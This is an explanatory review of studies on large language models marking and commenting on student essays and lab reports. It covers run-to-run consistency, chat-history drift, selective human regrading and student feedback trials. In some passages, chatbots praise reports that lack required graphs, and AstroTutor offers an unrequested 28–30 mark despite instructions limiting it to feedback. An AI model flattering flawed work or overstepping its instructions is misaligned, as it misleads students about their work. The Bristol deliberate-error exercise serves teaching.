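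The human marks were a poor standard as well. The five markers' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.05 with each other. The researchers estimate a single marker's reliability, r, at 0.035. By a standard formula, the average of five markers then has a reliability of 5r / (1 + 4r), or about 0.15. As in Montevideo, noise in the human marks limits how well any grader could agree with them, and here even a perfect grader would reach a correlation of only about 0.39. The average of the models' marks reached 0.09 or less. But the estimate of r is uncertain and could be zero, in which case the human marks would contain no shared ranking for a grader to match. DeepSeek ranked the essays similarly each time it marked them, but the human marks are too noisy to tell whether it was ranking them by quality.

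### What carries over to lab reports

The same Olympiad study includes the work closest to a lab report. At India's team selection camp, 26 candidates took three experimental exams and handed in handwritten tables, graphs, fitted lines, uncertainties and conclusions. GPT-5.5 marked these using detailed rubrics, and Pathak and colleagues compared its marks with the official ones, which a second examiner had checked.

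After the researchers revised the instructions, the model gave exactly the official mark on 56% of the experimental parts, up from 45%, and on 75% of the theory parts. It was more than one point away on 14% of the experimental parts and 6% of the theory parts. Results on new exams would probably be somewhat worse, because the researchers made the revision after studying disagreements on the same scripts.

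Some of the difficulty came from broad criteria. When the researchers compared separate marks for items such as the table, the graph and the uncertainty, exact agreement was 77%. The model usually recognised plotted points, fitted lines and slopes. It was weaker when a mark depended on whether the data, fit, uncertainty and conclusion supported one another. GPT-5.4 was similarly weak at marking conclusions in Montevideo.

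The Durham results for plots suggest that models can check whether a lab graph has labelled axes, units and a sensible scale. The results for exam questions suggest that they can check a calculation if they have the correct value to compare it with. The essay results apply least directly, because a grader can compare the claims in a discussion of an experiment with the data. People can also mark such discussions more consistently than the Durham essays, as the trained raters in Cincinnati did with a detailed rubric. But a criterion such as "quality of discussion, out of 10" relies on an overall impression, as an essay mark does. With such a criterion, adding marked samples to the prompt could make the tool's average look right while its ranking of the reports remained poor.

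Since a lab report rarely has a single answer key, a teacher might give the model a good report from last year as an example. If that report gives a pendulum's period as 1.83 seconds, the model could treat that number as the correct answer and mark down a group that used a longer string and correctly measured 2.01 seconds. It would be safer to put the formula and an acceptable margin in the rubric and use a spreadsheet to calculate the expected period from each group's string length, so the model can compare each group's result with the right value.

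## Grading the same work again with another run, model or university

An AI grader can be inconsistent in four ways. The same model can give the same report different marks on different days. Two models can give it different marks. Within one long chat, a model's standard can shift as it grades more reports. And a tool that agrees with the teachers at one university can disagree with those at another.

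Nobody seems to have tested all four on lab reports. The evidence comes from graduate reading reports, answers to programming questions, essays and other coursework. Only one of these collections, from three UK universities, contains some research and lab reports.

### Three runs over 180 reading reports

*Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 180 reports from a graduate software engineering course. Each student chose one of seven research papers and wrote a report on it. Five PhD students had graded the reports, one grader per report.

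The researchers used Grok-4.1-Fast, from xAI, and GPT-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They sent each model the course requirements, summaries of the seven papers and one student's report at a time, and asked for a letter grade with comments. Each model graded the whole set three times at temperature zero, without memory of the other reports.

Zhou and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between reports rather than between gradings. It is 1 when repeated gradings agree perfectly. Grok's three runs agreed moderately, at 0.67 or slightly above. GPT's runs agreed poorly, below 0.50, and the two models also agreed poorly with each other. The models also differed in how high they graded overall, so a class's grades could have depended on which model its teacher chose.

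The rounding effects that Thinking Machines described may explain part of the variation between runs at temperature zero. The researchers also reached both models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers that may run the same open model on different software.

A manual spot-check of Grok's comments found no factual errors, so accurate comments do not guarantee a stable grade.

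The researchers took the 29 reports that human graders had given a B or lower and counted how many of them each model also ranked near the bottom.

| Low-graded reports found, out of 29 | In the model's lowest 20% | In its lowest 30% | In its lowest 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, three separate runs | 7, 8, 7 | 8, 10, 8 | 14, 12, 9 |
| GPT, average of the runs | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Grok, three separate runs | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 11, 10 | 14, 15, 16 |
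| Grok, average of the runs | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| Expected from a random order | 5.8 | 8.7 | 11.6 |

Neither model did much better than chance. A random order would match even Grok's best result, 16 out of 29, about one time in 20. A teacher who reread only the reports in a model's lowest fifth would have missed at least 20 of the 29.

Averaging did not reliably help either. The lowest fifth of reports by the average of GPT's three runs contained fewer of the low-graded reports than the lowest fifth from any single run. Averaging reduces errors that differ between runs, but not errors the runs share. Suppose a teacher gives a report 60, and a model's marks for it scatter around 70 with a standard deviation of 3. The typical error of a single run is √(10² + 3²), or 10.4 points. Averaging three runs cuts the variance to a third, so the typical error falls only to √(10² + 3²/3), or 10.1 points.

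The human grades are an uncertain standard here. One PhD student graded each report, mostly by personal judgement, and the researchers assumed a low grade was right if the student had not appealed. Some reports also got low grades for breaking rules such as the word limit, which has little to do with how well the student understood the paper.

### When earlier gradings stay in the conversation

Many teachers would paste one report after another into the same chat, so each new request would include all the earlier reports and grades. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having Grok grade the first 50 reports in separate requests, then in one continuous session in alphabetical order of file name, then in another in reverse order. They ran each version three times and averaged the grades.

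When Grok graded the reports with the conversation history included, its grades differed significantly from those it gave in separate requests, regardless of the grading order. The ranking of the reports also changed.

| Grading conditions compared | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Separate requests and alphabetical session | 0.37 |
| Separate requests and reverse session | 0.51 |
| Alphabetical session and reverse session | 0.53 |

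Grok's single runs on the full set had agreed at 0.67 or better. By a standard formula, 3r / (1 + 2r), averages of three such runs should agree at about 0.86. So the session seems to have changed the ranking much more than chance variation between runs would.

When a model grades reports in one continuous session, a student's grade can depend on every report and grade that came before. The model may treat these as precedents, so that an average report looks strong after ten weak ones, or an early generous grade sets the standard for later ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a long history may also draw the model's attention away from the report it is supposed to grade.

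If file names begin with surnames and the teacher always uploads files in the same order, the same students will be at the start and end of the session each time. Any advantage or disadvantage of a position would then recur with every assignment and could add up over a term.

Grok's overall level of grades did not differ significantly between alphabetical and reverse order, so the order mainly affected which students got the higher grades. The size of this effect is unclear because some of the difference between the sessions must be ordinary variation, and the researchers do not report how well two sessions in the same order agreed.

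The evidence that a history makes the grades worse is also weak. Of the 12 low-graded reports, Grok put 5 (42%) in its lowest fifth when it graded separately, 4 (33%) in the alphabetical session and 3 (25%) in the reverse session.

The researchers looked for a simple pattern in the drift and found none, so a teacher could not correct for it afterwards. They recommend starting a new session for each batch of reports, but reports within a batch could still influence one another. Starting a new session for each report avoids this. A teacher who wants to know which mistakes were common can ask in a separate request once the grades are final.

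### Scoring each answer 20 times

Variation between runs can also show a teacher which marks to check. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a procedure called SURE (Selective Uncertainty-based Re-Evaluation) in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*. They tested it on work by 46 graduate students in a programming course for psychologists. The five assignments contained 130 coding exercises and open questions, each scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

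Three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5-nano and GPT-oss-20b, graded the answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The model scores the same answer 20 times with the same rubric.
2. The most frequent score becomes the provisional score. If 13 runs give 0.75, five give 0.5 and two give 1, the provisional score is 0.75.
3. The share of runs that gave this score is the certainty, here 13/20, or 0.65.
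4. If the certainty is below 0.7, a teacher grades the answer by hand, and the teacher's score replaces the provisional one.

The researchers chose the threshold on the first assignment. For each of 56 set-ups, they found the value with the highest F1, a measure that balances catching wrong scores against sparing the teacher unnecessary checks. The median of these values was 0.7, and they applied it unchanged to the other four assignments.

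They also pooled the scores of all three models, so that an answer would count as uncertain if the models' scores differed, even if each model's own uncertainty was low.

Up to four of the researchers graded each answer, and they agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.92. They treated the most common human score as correct. They then checked whether the AI procedure's overall grade for each student fell within the range of grades the human graders would have given. The table shows the results for the pooled models, with errors in points on the Dutch ten-point scale.

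| Assignment | Grades within the human range, vote only | Grades within the human range, after regrading | Largest error, vote only | Largest error, after regrading | Grading time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 91% | 1.4 | 0.4 | 55–58% |
| 3 | 26% | 89% | 1.8 | 0.3 | 44–50% |
| 4 | 54% | 91% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 26–29% |
| 5 | 48% | 85% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 45–46% |

Most of the improvement came from the human regrading. Voting alone usually helped a little, but not always. On the third assignment, it raised the share of GPT-5-nano's grades within the human range from 9% to 13%. On the fifth, it lowered GPT-4.1-nano's share from 22% to 11%. The models tended to score students too low, and voting only partly corrected this.

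The results after regrading are probably too good because the regrading was simulated. For each flagged answer, the researchers randomly picked one of the scores that the human graders had already given. Those graders had also set the standard, so a regraded answer was very likely to count as correct. A new teacher would probably match that standard less often, and the simulation didn't account for how seeing the model's score might influence the teacher.

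### Wrong in all 20 runs

Certainty measures only how consistently the model gives the same score. If it makes the same mistake every time, the certainty is 1.0 and the teacher never gets the answer to check. Korthals and colleagues found that wrong scores were often unanimous or nearly unanimous across runs. GPT-oss-20b, for example, flagged so few answers that it saved 78% to 87% of the grading time, but only 52% of its grades on the third assignment were within the human range, even after regrading.

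A badly worded rubric can cause this kind of error. An earlier version of the course rubric told the grader to deduct a point if the student did not explicitly mention division by zero. OpenAI's GPT-4o often penalised students who had written that "you cannot divide by 0", and 45% of the scores on that question were wrong. After the researchers reworded the rubric, 14% were wrong, although that figure comes from different models. Every run receives the same rubric, so 20 runs can all make the same wrong deduction.

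Damaged text would have the same effect on lab reports. In Montevideo, a program dropped the square root from s/√N before GPT-5.4 received the text. Grading that text 20 times would very likely produce the same wrong criticism almost every time, with a certainty close to 1. The teacher would then have less reason to check the comment than if it had varied between runs.

Adding different models can expose some of these errors. In a later analysis, the researchers had the larger GPT-5 score each answer seven times. Its majority votes put 78% of course grades within the human range, and regrading the flagged answers raised this to 87% while saving about 93% of the grading time. They then pooled GPT-5's scores with those of two much weaker graders, Codestral 25.01 and Llama 3.3 70B. This lowered the share of course grades within the range to 24% before regrading, but the weaker models' disagreement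 with GPT-5 sent many more answers to human graders. After regrading, 96% of course grades were within the range, and the procedure still saved about 40% of the grading time.

So a model that grades poorly can still help flag possible errors. This check misses an error when all the models make the same one, as the five in the Durham study sometimes did. It also takes computing time. Scoring 46 students' answers to 130 questions 20 times with each of three models requires nearly 359,000 gradings.

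To use the procedure, a lab course would have to score each criterion separately on a scale with only a few levels, because 20 runs would rarely agree exactly on a total mark out of 100.

### Italian essays with stable averages and unstable rankings

Repeated gradings of the same work can look consistent by one measure and random by another. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment*, Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues (2025) had five models (Claude 3.5, DeepSeek v2, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4 and Mistral 24B) each grade 67 essays three times. The essays came from a master's course in psychology at the Università Cattolica in Milan. Students proposed a project to promote mental well-being in 2,500 to 3,000 words, and essays could earn up to 30 points for coherence, originality, pertinence and feasibility.

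The models' average marks barely changed between runs. Claude, for example, marked the essays 2.84, 2.82 and 2.75 points higher than the human raters on average. In their introduction, Gaggioli and colleagues describe the models as internally consistent, which is true for class averages.

The three runs, however, ranked the essays inconsistently. The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical rankings. For total marks, W was between 0.13 and 0.42, depending on the model. Three unrelated rankings would give about 0.33 on average. The highest value, 0.42, corresponds to an average correlation between runs of (3 × 0.42 − 1) / 2, or 0.13. With a correlation that low, a student ranked near the top in one run could easily have ranked near the bottom in the next.

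Some of the lowest values of W have a different cause. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 gave every essay the full 6 points for pertinence in every run. These marks were perfectly repeatable, but W was 0 because they did not distinguish one essay from another.

The models hardly agreed with the human raters beyond chance, with weighted kappa between −0.04 and 0.02. DeepSeek had the smallest typical error (root mean square), 2.4 points out of 30, but giving every essay the human average of 26.3 would have produced a smaller error, about 2.2.

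Two raters assessed the essays, but the researchers did not record who gave which mark, so they could not calculate how closely the raters agreed. Half of the human totals also fell between 25 and 28. As with the Durham essays, the human marks may have provided only a weak ranking for any grader to match.

### One set-up at three UK universities

The largest of these studies found nearly perfect agreement between runs and much weaker agreement with teachers. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) used 761 psychology assignments from the University of Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Nottingham. University staff had marked all of them for students' degrees. In March 2026, the researchers had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them at temperature zero.

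In *AI与人*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily* in June 2026, 张 (2026) described a project called OpRaise. The project had the same 761 assignments, three universities and three models as the study, so the news report and the paper do not count as independent findings.

Corsi and colleagues used about a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model, then tested the models on the other 608. In the UK degree classes, a mark of 70 or more is a First, the 60s are an upper second, the 50s a lower second and the 40s a Third.

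| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments in the test | 106 | 364 | 138 |
| Claude's rank correlation with the human marks | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini's rank correlation | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GPT's rank correlation | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Marks in the same class as the human mark | 55–62% | 34–37% | 48–57% |

Of the three models, GPT was the best at ranking the Cambridge work and the worst at ranking the Manchester work. A Manchester department that chose GPT because of the Cambridge result would have picked the least suitable model for ranking its students.

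The researchers cite earlier studies in which pairs of human markers correlated at 0.47 to 0.93 on similar work. The Cambridge results fall within this range, and the others are below it or just at its edge. The three universities kept only one agreed mark for each assignment, so the study cannot show how closely their own markers would have agreed.

#### The same mark every time

To test agreement between runs, the researchers had each model mark 165 of the assignments five times. The intraclass correlation was 0.998 for Claude, 0.999 for Gemini and 0.968 for GPT. Gemini put 99% of the assignments in the same degree class in all five runs, but in the main test it matched the human marker's class for only 44%.

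This result shows high reliability but low validity. A teacher who tested Gemini by submitting an essay twice would get the same mark both times and might conclude that it was right. SURE would hardly help, because it would flag almost no marks from a model that almost never changes them.

GPT was somewhat less consistent, and 13% of the assignments changed class at least once in five runs. This probably happens mostly to work near a class boundary, where a shift of one permitted mark is enough to change the class.

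Corsi and colleagues' results may differ from the Hong Kong and Italian results partly because they accessed each model directly through its provider, while the other two teams used OpenRouter. The models and tasks also differed, so the cause is uncertain. A department should therefore measure consistency on the set-up it will use.

#### Marks squeezed towards the middle

All three models avoided extreme marks. When human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. The models' marks were nearly 12 points higher than the human marks for work that humans had marked below 50, and about 12 points lower for First-class work. For work that humans had marked 60 to 64, they were only 1.7 points lower.

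With the combined models' average mark of 60.9 and slope of 0.27, an essay with a human mark of 45 would get about 56, and one with a human mark of 75 would get about 64. A Third would become a lower second, and a First would become an upper second.

Some of this would happen with a second human marker too, because an essay that gets an unusually high mark from one person has often been a little lucky, and the next marker will probably give it less. But that cannot explain everything, because the models' marks were also less spread out than the human ones, by 17% to 54% depending on the model and university.

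The researchers tried to correct the marks afterwards. Adding 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks reduced the mean absolute error from 7.4 to 6.7 points. Stretching Claude's marks to match the spread of the human marks raised the error to 7.6, because stretching also enlarges every mistake.

One version of the prompt included a warning that language models tend to bunch their marks in the middle and an instruction to use the whole scale. No model graded more accurately with this prompt, and Claude graded slightly less accurately.

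#### No best prompt

The researchers compared 27 prompts for each model, combining three levels of rubric detail, three ways of telling the model about the usual spread of marks, and three ways of arriving at a mark, such as choosing the degree class first. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points depending on the prompt, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5.

The full university rubric did not make any of the models more accurate, and it made Gemini worse by about 1.3 points on average. This result is not a reason for lab courses to drop their rubrics. The university rubric described work in each grade class in general terms, whereas a lab rubric can include checkable requirements, such as a stated uncertainty.

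The prompt that worked best for Gemini across all three universities ranked only 18th out of 27 at Cambridge. But the researchers had just 27 Cambridge assignments for this comparison, so the best prompt there may have come first by chance. A lecturer who tries a dozen prompts on 20 lab reports and keeps the best one has the same problem, and should test that prompt on reports that weren't used to choose it.

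#### What a second model adds

Averaging the marks from three models, each made by a different company, did no better than the best single model at any of the universities. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% that the researchers would expect if the errors were independent. Averaging cannot cancel errors that go in the same direction. Some of these shared errors may be errors in the human mark, which would make all three models look wrong together.

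The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Met, even though their agreement with the human markers was lowest there. Averaging the models' grades still protects a department that cannot tell in advance which model will suit it, because the average did nearly as well as the best model at every university.

#### Why the universities differed

The models' average error was 3.1 points larger at Manchester Met than at Cambridge. Only about 0.4 points of that difference is explained by Manchester Met having more very good and very weak work, which the models mark badly. Even on work that the human markers had put in the 60s, the models were off by 5.4 points at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

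The study cannot separate the remaining causes. The Cambridge work was all exam essays, while Manchester Met's was coursework of several kinds. The marking conventions may also have differed, and the human marks may have been less repeatable at one university than at another.

The models' marks also depended more than human marks on how an assignment was written. Measures of vocabulary, sentence structure and length, together with the university, explained 39% of the variation in the models' average mark but 11% of the variation in the human marks. Longer and more complex sentences were associated with higher marks from the models but had no detectable association with human marks.

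#### The August reports of generous AI marking

Corsi and colleagues found that all three models marked lower than people on average at all three universities, but Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (August 2026) reported that researchers had found AI tools typically give higher marks than people. The article appears to describe a different study, probably the one that IT之家's *卡迪夫大学新研究：AI尚无法像人类教师一样可靠地批改作业* (2026) covered two days earlier. In that study, researchers from Cardiff and Melbourne had two versions of ChatGPT mark 50 pieces of bioscience work.

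Both findings can be true. A model that pulls marks towards 61 will mark a class that averages 55 too high and one that averages 68 too low. The average difference between AI and human marks depends partly on how strong the class is, so a department cannot assume that AI will err in the same direction with its own students as in news reports.

#### Research and lab reports

The study's closest evidence on lab reports comes from Manchester Met, where 122 of the 456 assignments were research reports. In the test, the models' combined marks were on average 6.0 points too low for research and lab reports and 1.4 points too low for coursework essays. Individually, the three models marked the reports 5.4 to 6.6 points too low. The typical size of the error, ignoring its direction, did not differ reliably between types of work.

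A shift of 6 points is more than half a degree class. If a module combined essays and lab reports and a model marked both, students would lose more marks on the reports for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results, and they do not know what caused the difference. The difference matches the Montevideo trial, in which GPT-5.4 also marked lab reports lower than the instructors did.

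Corsi and colleagues recommend that each university test AI marking on its own assignments and repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes. A lab course could have two teachers independently mark a sample of its reports and compare the model's marks with both of theirs. The sample should include enough failing and excellent reports, because a model that gives marks too close to the middle can look accurate on a sample of average ones.

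## AI feedback given to students on lab reports in physics and engineering courses

If a department finds that its AI gives marks 6 points too low, it can add 6 points to each one. It can't correct a wrong comment this way, because the student may already have used it to rewrite the report. Comments therefore need separate tests of whether they are right and what students do with them.

Researchers have tried AI comments on lab reports in at least three ways. At two US universities, the researchers themselves judged comments on old reports. At Durham University, 15 students rated comments that staff had checked first. At the University of Bristol, 374 students got comments on their drafts and knew in advance that some were wrong.

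### Sixty old engineering reports

Kim and Riley (2025), in *Exploring the Capability of Generative AI*, used 60 student reports on tensile tests, in which a machine pulls on a sample of material to measure properties such as strength and stiffness. The reports came from courses at Oregon Institute of Technology and Washington State University Vancouver. Kim and Riley removed names and dates, gave the reports and the rubric to Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT-4o, and asked for a score and a short explanation for each criterion. An instructor, a graduate assistant and undergraduate assistants had already marked the reports without AI.

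Copilot's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.74, and ChatGPT's at 0.82. These figures pool four classes, so they probably partly reflect differences in average marks between the classes. Within single classes, the rank correlation ranged from 0.46 (ChatGPT and an undergraduate assistant) to 0.83 (ChatGPT and the instructor). Kim and Riley suggest that the chatbots agree best with expert markers, but the class with the lowest correlation had only ten reports, so a figure of 0.46 could easily arise by chance.

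In one class of 20, they also compared the scores criterion by criterion. Each criterion was worth 20 points.

| Criterion | Assistant's average | ChatGPT's average | Average gap, ChatGPT | Average gap, Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical background | 17.6 | 17.0 | 8% | 9% |
| Tables and figures | 16.3 | 15.6 | 8% | 19% |
| Data analysis and comparisons | 14.5 | 15.5 | 21% | 20% |
| Structure and conventions | 17.3 | 16.3 | 6% | 14% |

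For data analysis, ChatGPT's average score was only one point above the assistant's, but their scores for the same report typically differed by about three points. So ChatGPT must have scored some reports too high and others too low, and its explanations would have misled the two groups of students in opposite ways.

Kim and Riley also compared the written comments. Many reports had no human comments. The assistants' comments were often as brief as "add more detail", and one misspelled "paste" as "poast". The chatbots wrote more, in an encouraging tone, and covered the points in the rubric. Kim and Riley consider the chatbots' comments an improvement.

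Longer comments do not always contain more information, though. The graduate assistant told one student, "Could have more technical background." Copilot used two sentences, mainly adding that the report should connect better with "the audience's expectations", a phrase from the rubric. Neither comment named the missing background. ChatGPT gave a suggestion the student could act on, which was to explain why engineers measure these properties and how the properties affect product design.

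The researchers then reread several reports on which the chatbots and the human markers disagreed. One report lacked the required stress-strain curves, which show how a material responds as the force on it grows. The instructor had ranked it 9th, while Copilot ranked it 17th and ChatGPT 14th, so the chatbots' rankings were arguably fairer. But ChatGPT's overall comment praised the "good visuals and structure", and Copilot's praised the structure. Neither comment mentioned the missing curves, so the student would have received a lower mark without knowing why.

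In another report, the introduction and procedure took up nearly half the pages, the results had no interpretation, and the conclusion was one sentence. The assistant ranked it 12th, and the chatbots ranked it 4th and 6th. ChatGPT's summary began by praising the "detailed procedures and results".

The human markers missed things too. One undergraduate assistant ranked a report third in the class even though its stress-strain diagrams were incomplete. A chatbot correctly commented that the report had little statistical analysis and few comparisons with expected values, but Copilot's overall comment praised its "error-free calculations", a phrase close to the rubric's wording.

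The two researchers judged the comments themselves and did not count how many were wrong. No student received the comments, so the pilot shows what students might have read but not how they would have responded.

### A Durham tool that left the science alone

*Prompting Better Feedback* (Mills, Mizouri and Peach, 2025) describes a tool for first-year physics reports at Durham. Before building it, the researchers surveyed 110 physics and natural sciences students from all four years. Among the first-years, 77% were confident they could write a good results section, but only 34% were confident about their writing style and 25% about the error appendix. Across all years, 70% disagreed that AI-generated content was accurate, and 87% wanted a person to check AI feedback even on practice reports. Thirteen students wrote that wrong advice on a practice report could carry over into assessed work.

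The researchers gave a customised ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, the marking criteria, lecture material and examples of good reports. It listed strengths, weaknesses and suggested improvements for each section of a report, then offered to rewrite the weakest section. To limit invented criticism, they told it not to comment on the scientific content or the graphs. They converted the reports to Word files by hand because the tool read PDFs unreliably.

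These restrictions made sense for a tool focused on writing style, but they prevented it from giving students feedback on whether they had calculated an uncertainty correctly or whether a conclusion followed from a graph. It offered little help with the error appendix, which worried first-years the most.

Fifteen first-year students tried the tool on their practice reports. Experienced markers read the tool's comments before the students did and added notes wherever they found something inaccurate or misleading. Mills and colleagues do not report how many notes the markers added, so the tool's error rate in this trial is unknown. The students also rated the feedback only after the markers had corrected it.

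Fourteen of the 15 students found the AI feedback valuable, and 13 expected it to improve their writing. Twelve thought it was at least as easy to understand as their original marker's comments, but only six thought it was at least as useful overall. Nine found the comments clear and specific. The students' ratings came to 64 out of 75 for usefulness and 51 out of 75 for accuracy.

Three students reported that the AI feedback contradicted their marker's. A few said it had overlooked information in a different section of their report, and one said it asked for detail that had little bearing on the experiment. Nine said the rewritten section helped them understand what style to aim for, but four found the language too polished or "inhuman". Some rewrites would also have broken the page limit.

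Thirteen of the 15 already had a positive view of AI, so other students might have been less pleased. Ratings are also a weak test of accuracy, since a first-year may not recognise a wrong comment about something they are still learning. *Feedback That Clicks* (Sirnoorkar and Rebello, 2025), a much larger study, has the same limitation. In an introductory physics course with 2,044 students, 1,661 completed an assignment in which they used three different prompts to ask an AI for feedback on their own argument about the slope of a graph, then ranked the results.

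Students strongly preferred feedback from structured prompts to feedback from prompts they had written themselves. The most detailed prompt asked for the correct answer, the strengths and limitations of the student's argument, any gaps between that argument and the correct answer, and three ways to improve. A lab course could supply such a prompt, but the students' rankings do not show which feedback was correct or whether anyone learned from it.

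### Planted errors in Bristol

*AI-Generated Formative Feedback for Engineering Lab Reports* (Pyle, Ross and Nassehi, 2026) describes a first-year unit with 830 students. The researchers told the students that the AI feedback contained mistakes and gave them time in class to look for them. Of the 390 students who submitted a draft of their final lab report, 374 asked for AI feedback.

The model was Microsoft's Phi-4, which is small enough to run on a university-owned computer, so the reports did not go to an outside company. All students had used the same template, so software could split each report at its headings. The model checked 33 criteria one at a time and was usually given only the relevant section. For each, it gave a pass or a fail, a reason and, where relevant, a quotation from the report. This took about a minute per report, or a little over six hours for the whole group.

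Most of the criteria were narrow, such as whether the abstract described the aim. The researchers tried several models and report, without giving figures, that most of them usually agreed with people on criteria like this. The models did worse at judging whether the student had misidentified any sources of error, because that depends on knowledge of the experiment that is hard to put into a prompt. They were also sometimes stricter than people about small slips in the formatting of references. To judge whether the conclusion matches the results, a model would need at least two sections of the report in its prompt.

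The software then picked one or two criteria that the report had passed and told the model to argue that it had failed them. Students received the feedback in a workshop, right after reviewing one another's reports. In groups of about three, they had half an hour to go through it and decide on each point whether:

- they agreed
- the reason or evidence did not match what they had written
- the evidence was real but did not justify the verdict

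Every planted error changed a pass to a fail, so students got practice only with feedback that wrongly faulted correct work. None of the planted errors changed a fail to a pass, and errors of that kind are harder to notice.

The feedback also contained errors that nobody had planted. Even if the model were right on 95% of the criteria, a report would have 1.65 of these errors on average, about as many as were planted. Ten of the 23 students who described the exercise said inaccuracies were common. Six were confused by verdicts that contradicted each other, four found the errors easy to spot, and three thought the model was scanning for key phrases. The rules that Mixtral wrote for science answers had a similar weakness.

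Only 32 students responded to the survey, and apparently 27 of them answered the main questions, judging by the percentages. About 19 found the feedback useful, and 24 made some changes to their reports because of it. Fourteen said they learned most from the combination of AI feedback and peer review, 11 from peer review and two from AI feedback. The planted errors had little effect on how often students expected to check AI output. About six said they would check more often, two said less often, and the rest planned no change.

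Nobody compared the drafts with the final reports, so it is unclear whether those 24 students corrected mistakes or introduced new ones.

On the final report, 70% of the students who had received AI feedback passed, compared with 57% of those who had not. Pyle and colleagues warn that students who take up optional practice tend to do better anyway. This concern applies here because 440 of the 456 students without AI feedback had not submitted a draft, so they had also missed a chance to have classmates review it. The other 16 submitted a draft but declined the AI feedback, and they are too few for a useful comparison.

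### What a wrong comment does to a student

A wrong comment can harm a student in four ways, and the evidence for each is different.

No study of lab reports has documented a student making correct work worse because of a comment, though GPT-5.4's comment on the misread s/√N in Montevideo could have had this effect. The Bristol study comes closest. Most of its respondents revised their reports after reading feedback with known errors, but any harm to correct work is only inferred.

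When an AI tool misses a fault or praises it, the fault can stay in the student's report. Researchers have observed the effect of such feedback on learning, though not with lab reports. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a study of AI feedback in statistics courses, cites Li and colleagues (2023), who found that wrong feedback can harm students, especially when it calls a wrong answer correct, because students find that error harder to detect. Kim and Riley observed misleading comments on lab reports, such as praise for a report that lacked its main graph, but did not observe their effects.

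A tool can also reassure students with a grade nobody asked it to give. In *Generative AI in Higher Education Laboratory Learning*, Tuveri and Riggio (2026) studied AstroTutor, a customised ChatGPT for a master's astrophysics course at the University of Cagliari. Its instructions limited it to explanations and formative feedback. But after reviewing a student's plan for observing a star, it suggested that the work might earn 28 to 30 marks out of 30, without access to the instructor's judgement. A student who believed it could reasonably have stopped revising, although the researchers do not report that this student did.

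Students lose time when they have to watch for an AI's mistakes, as two AstroTutor users described doing. One reported "too many hallucinations" in definitions of physical concepts and checked the answers against other sources. The other noticed a badly written formula for the difference in brightness between two stars. Astronomers calculate this from the logarithm of a ratio of two brightnesses, so the units cancel. AstroTutor had written it as one logarithm minus another, which has no mathematical meaning because each logarithm contained a quantity with units. Both versions give the same number if the units match, so redoing the calculation would not have exposed the problem. The student recognised it because the instructor had stressed the point in class. Nobody measured how long the checking took.

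**The student trusts later feedback less.** In Bristol, 14 of the 25 students who commented on the use of AI raised concerns about inaccuracies or invented content. Yet nine respondents said the experience made them more likely to use AI for feedback on their own work, and five said less likely. Losing some trust can help students if it makes them check feedback more carefully, but it harms them if they ignore later comments that are right. None of the three lab-report trials tested whether students did this.

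Students may not notice when AI feedback is wrong. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on statistics exams and found many trivial errors, such as a wrong word, but also some misleading explanations of statistical concepts. The researchers inferred from the comments that the likely result is a "silent" negative effect on learning, but they did not measure this effect in students.

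### A later test without AI

The best evidence on learning comes from *Human-centered GenAI feedback design in higher education* (Ates, 2026). Students in the experiment wrote arguments of 350 to 500 words rather than full lab reports, and only some of the tasks asked them to interpret laboratory work. However, the experiment was much larger than the lab-report trials and included a test some time after the feedback ended.

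Ates studied 1,176 first-year students in biology, chemistry and physics courses at four universities, and randomly assigned their 48 course sections to four kinds of feedback. Three times over six weeks, students wrote a draft, got feedback and revised the draft. The AI feedback came from GPT-5, which could criticise the draft and suggest changes but not rewrite it. In week 10, students wrote about a new topic under supervision, without AI or internet access.

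Raters scored each text's claim, evidence, reasoning, and treatment of limitations or other explanations, for a total of 4 to 16 points.

| Feedback before revising | Points gained from draft to revision | Score on the later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Comments from two classmates | 2.84 | 11.82 |
| GPT-5 comments | 3.41 | 11.46 |
| Self-evaluation, then GPT-5 comments | 4.07 | 12.61 |
| Self-evaluation, two classmates, GPT-5 comments and a memo on which advice the student took | 4.31 | 12.88 |

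Students who got only GPT-5 comments improved their drafts more than those who got comments from classmates. On the later test, where students wrote arguments on their own, the GPT-5 group scored 0.36 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. A course that judged its feedback tool only by the revised reports would have missed that the greater improvement did not show up on the test.

Students who evaluated their own draft before seeing the GPT-5 comments scored 1.15 points higher on the later test than those who went straight to the comments. Ates found that this group also acted on more of the feedback and planned their revisions more carefully. In interviews, students said that judging their own work first helped them treat the AI's comments as a comparison rather than an answer key.

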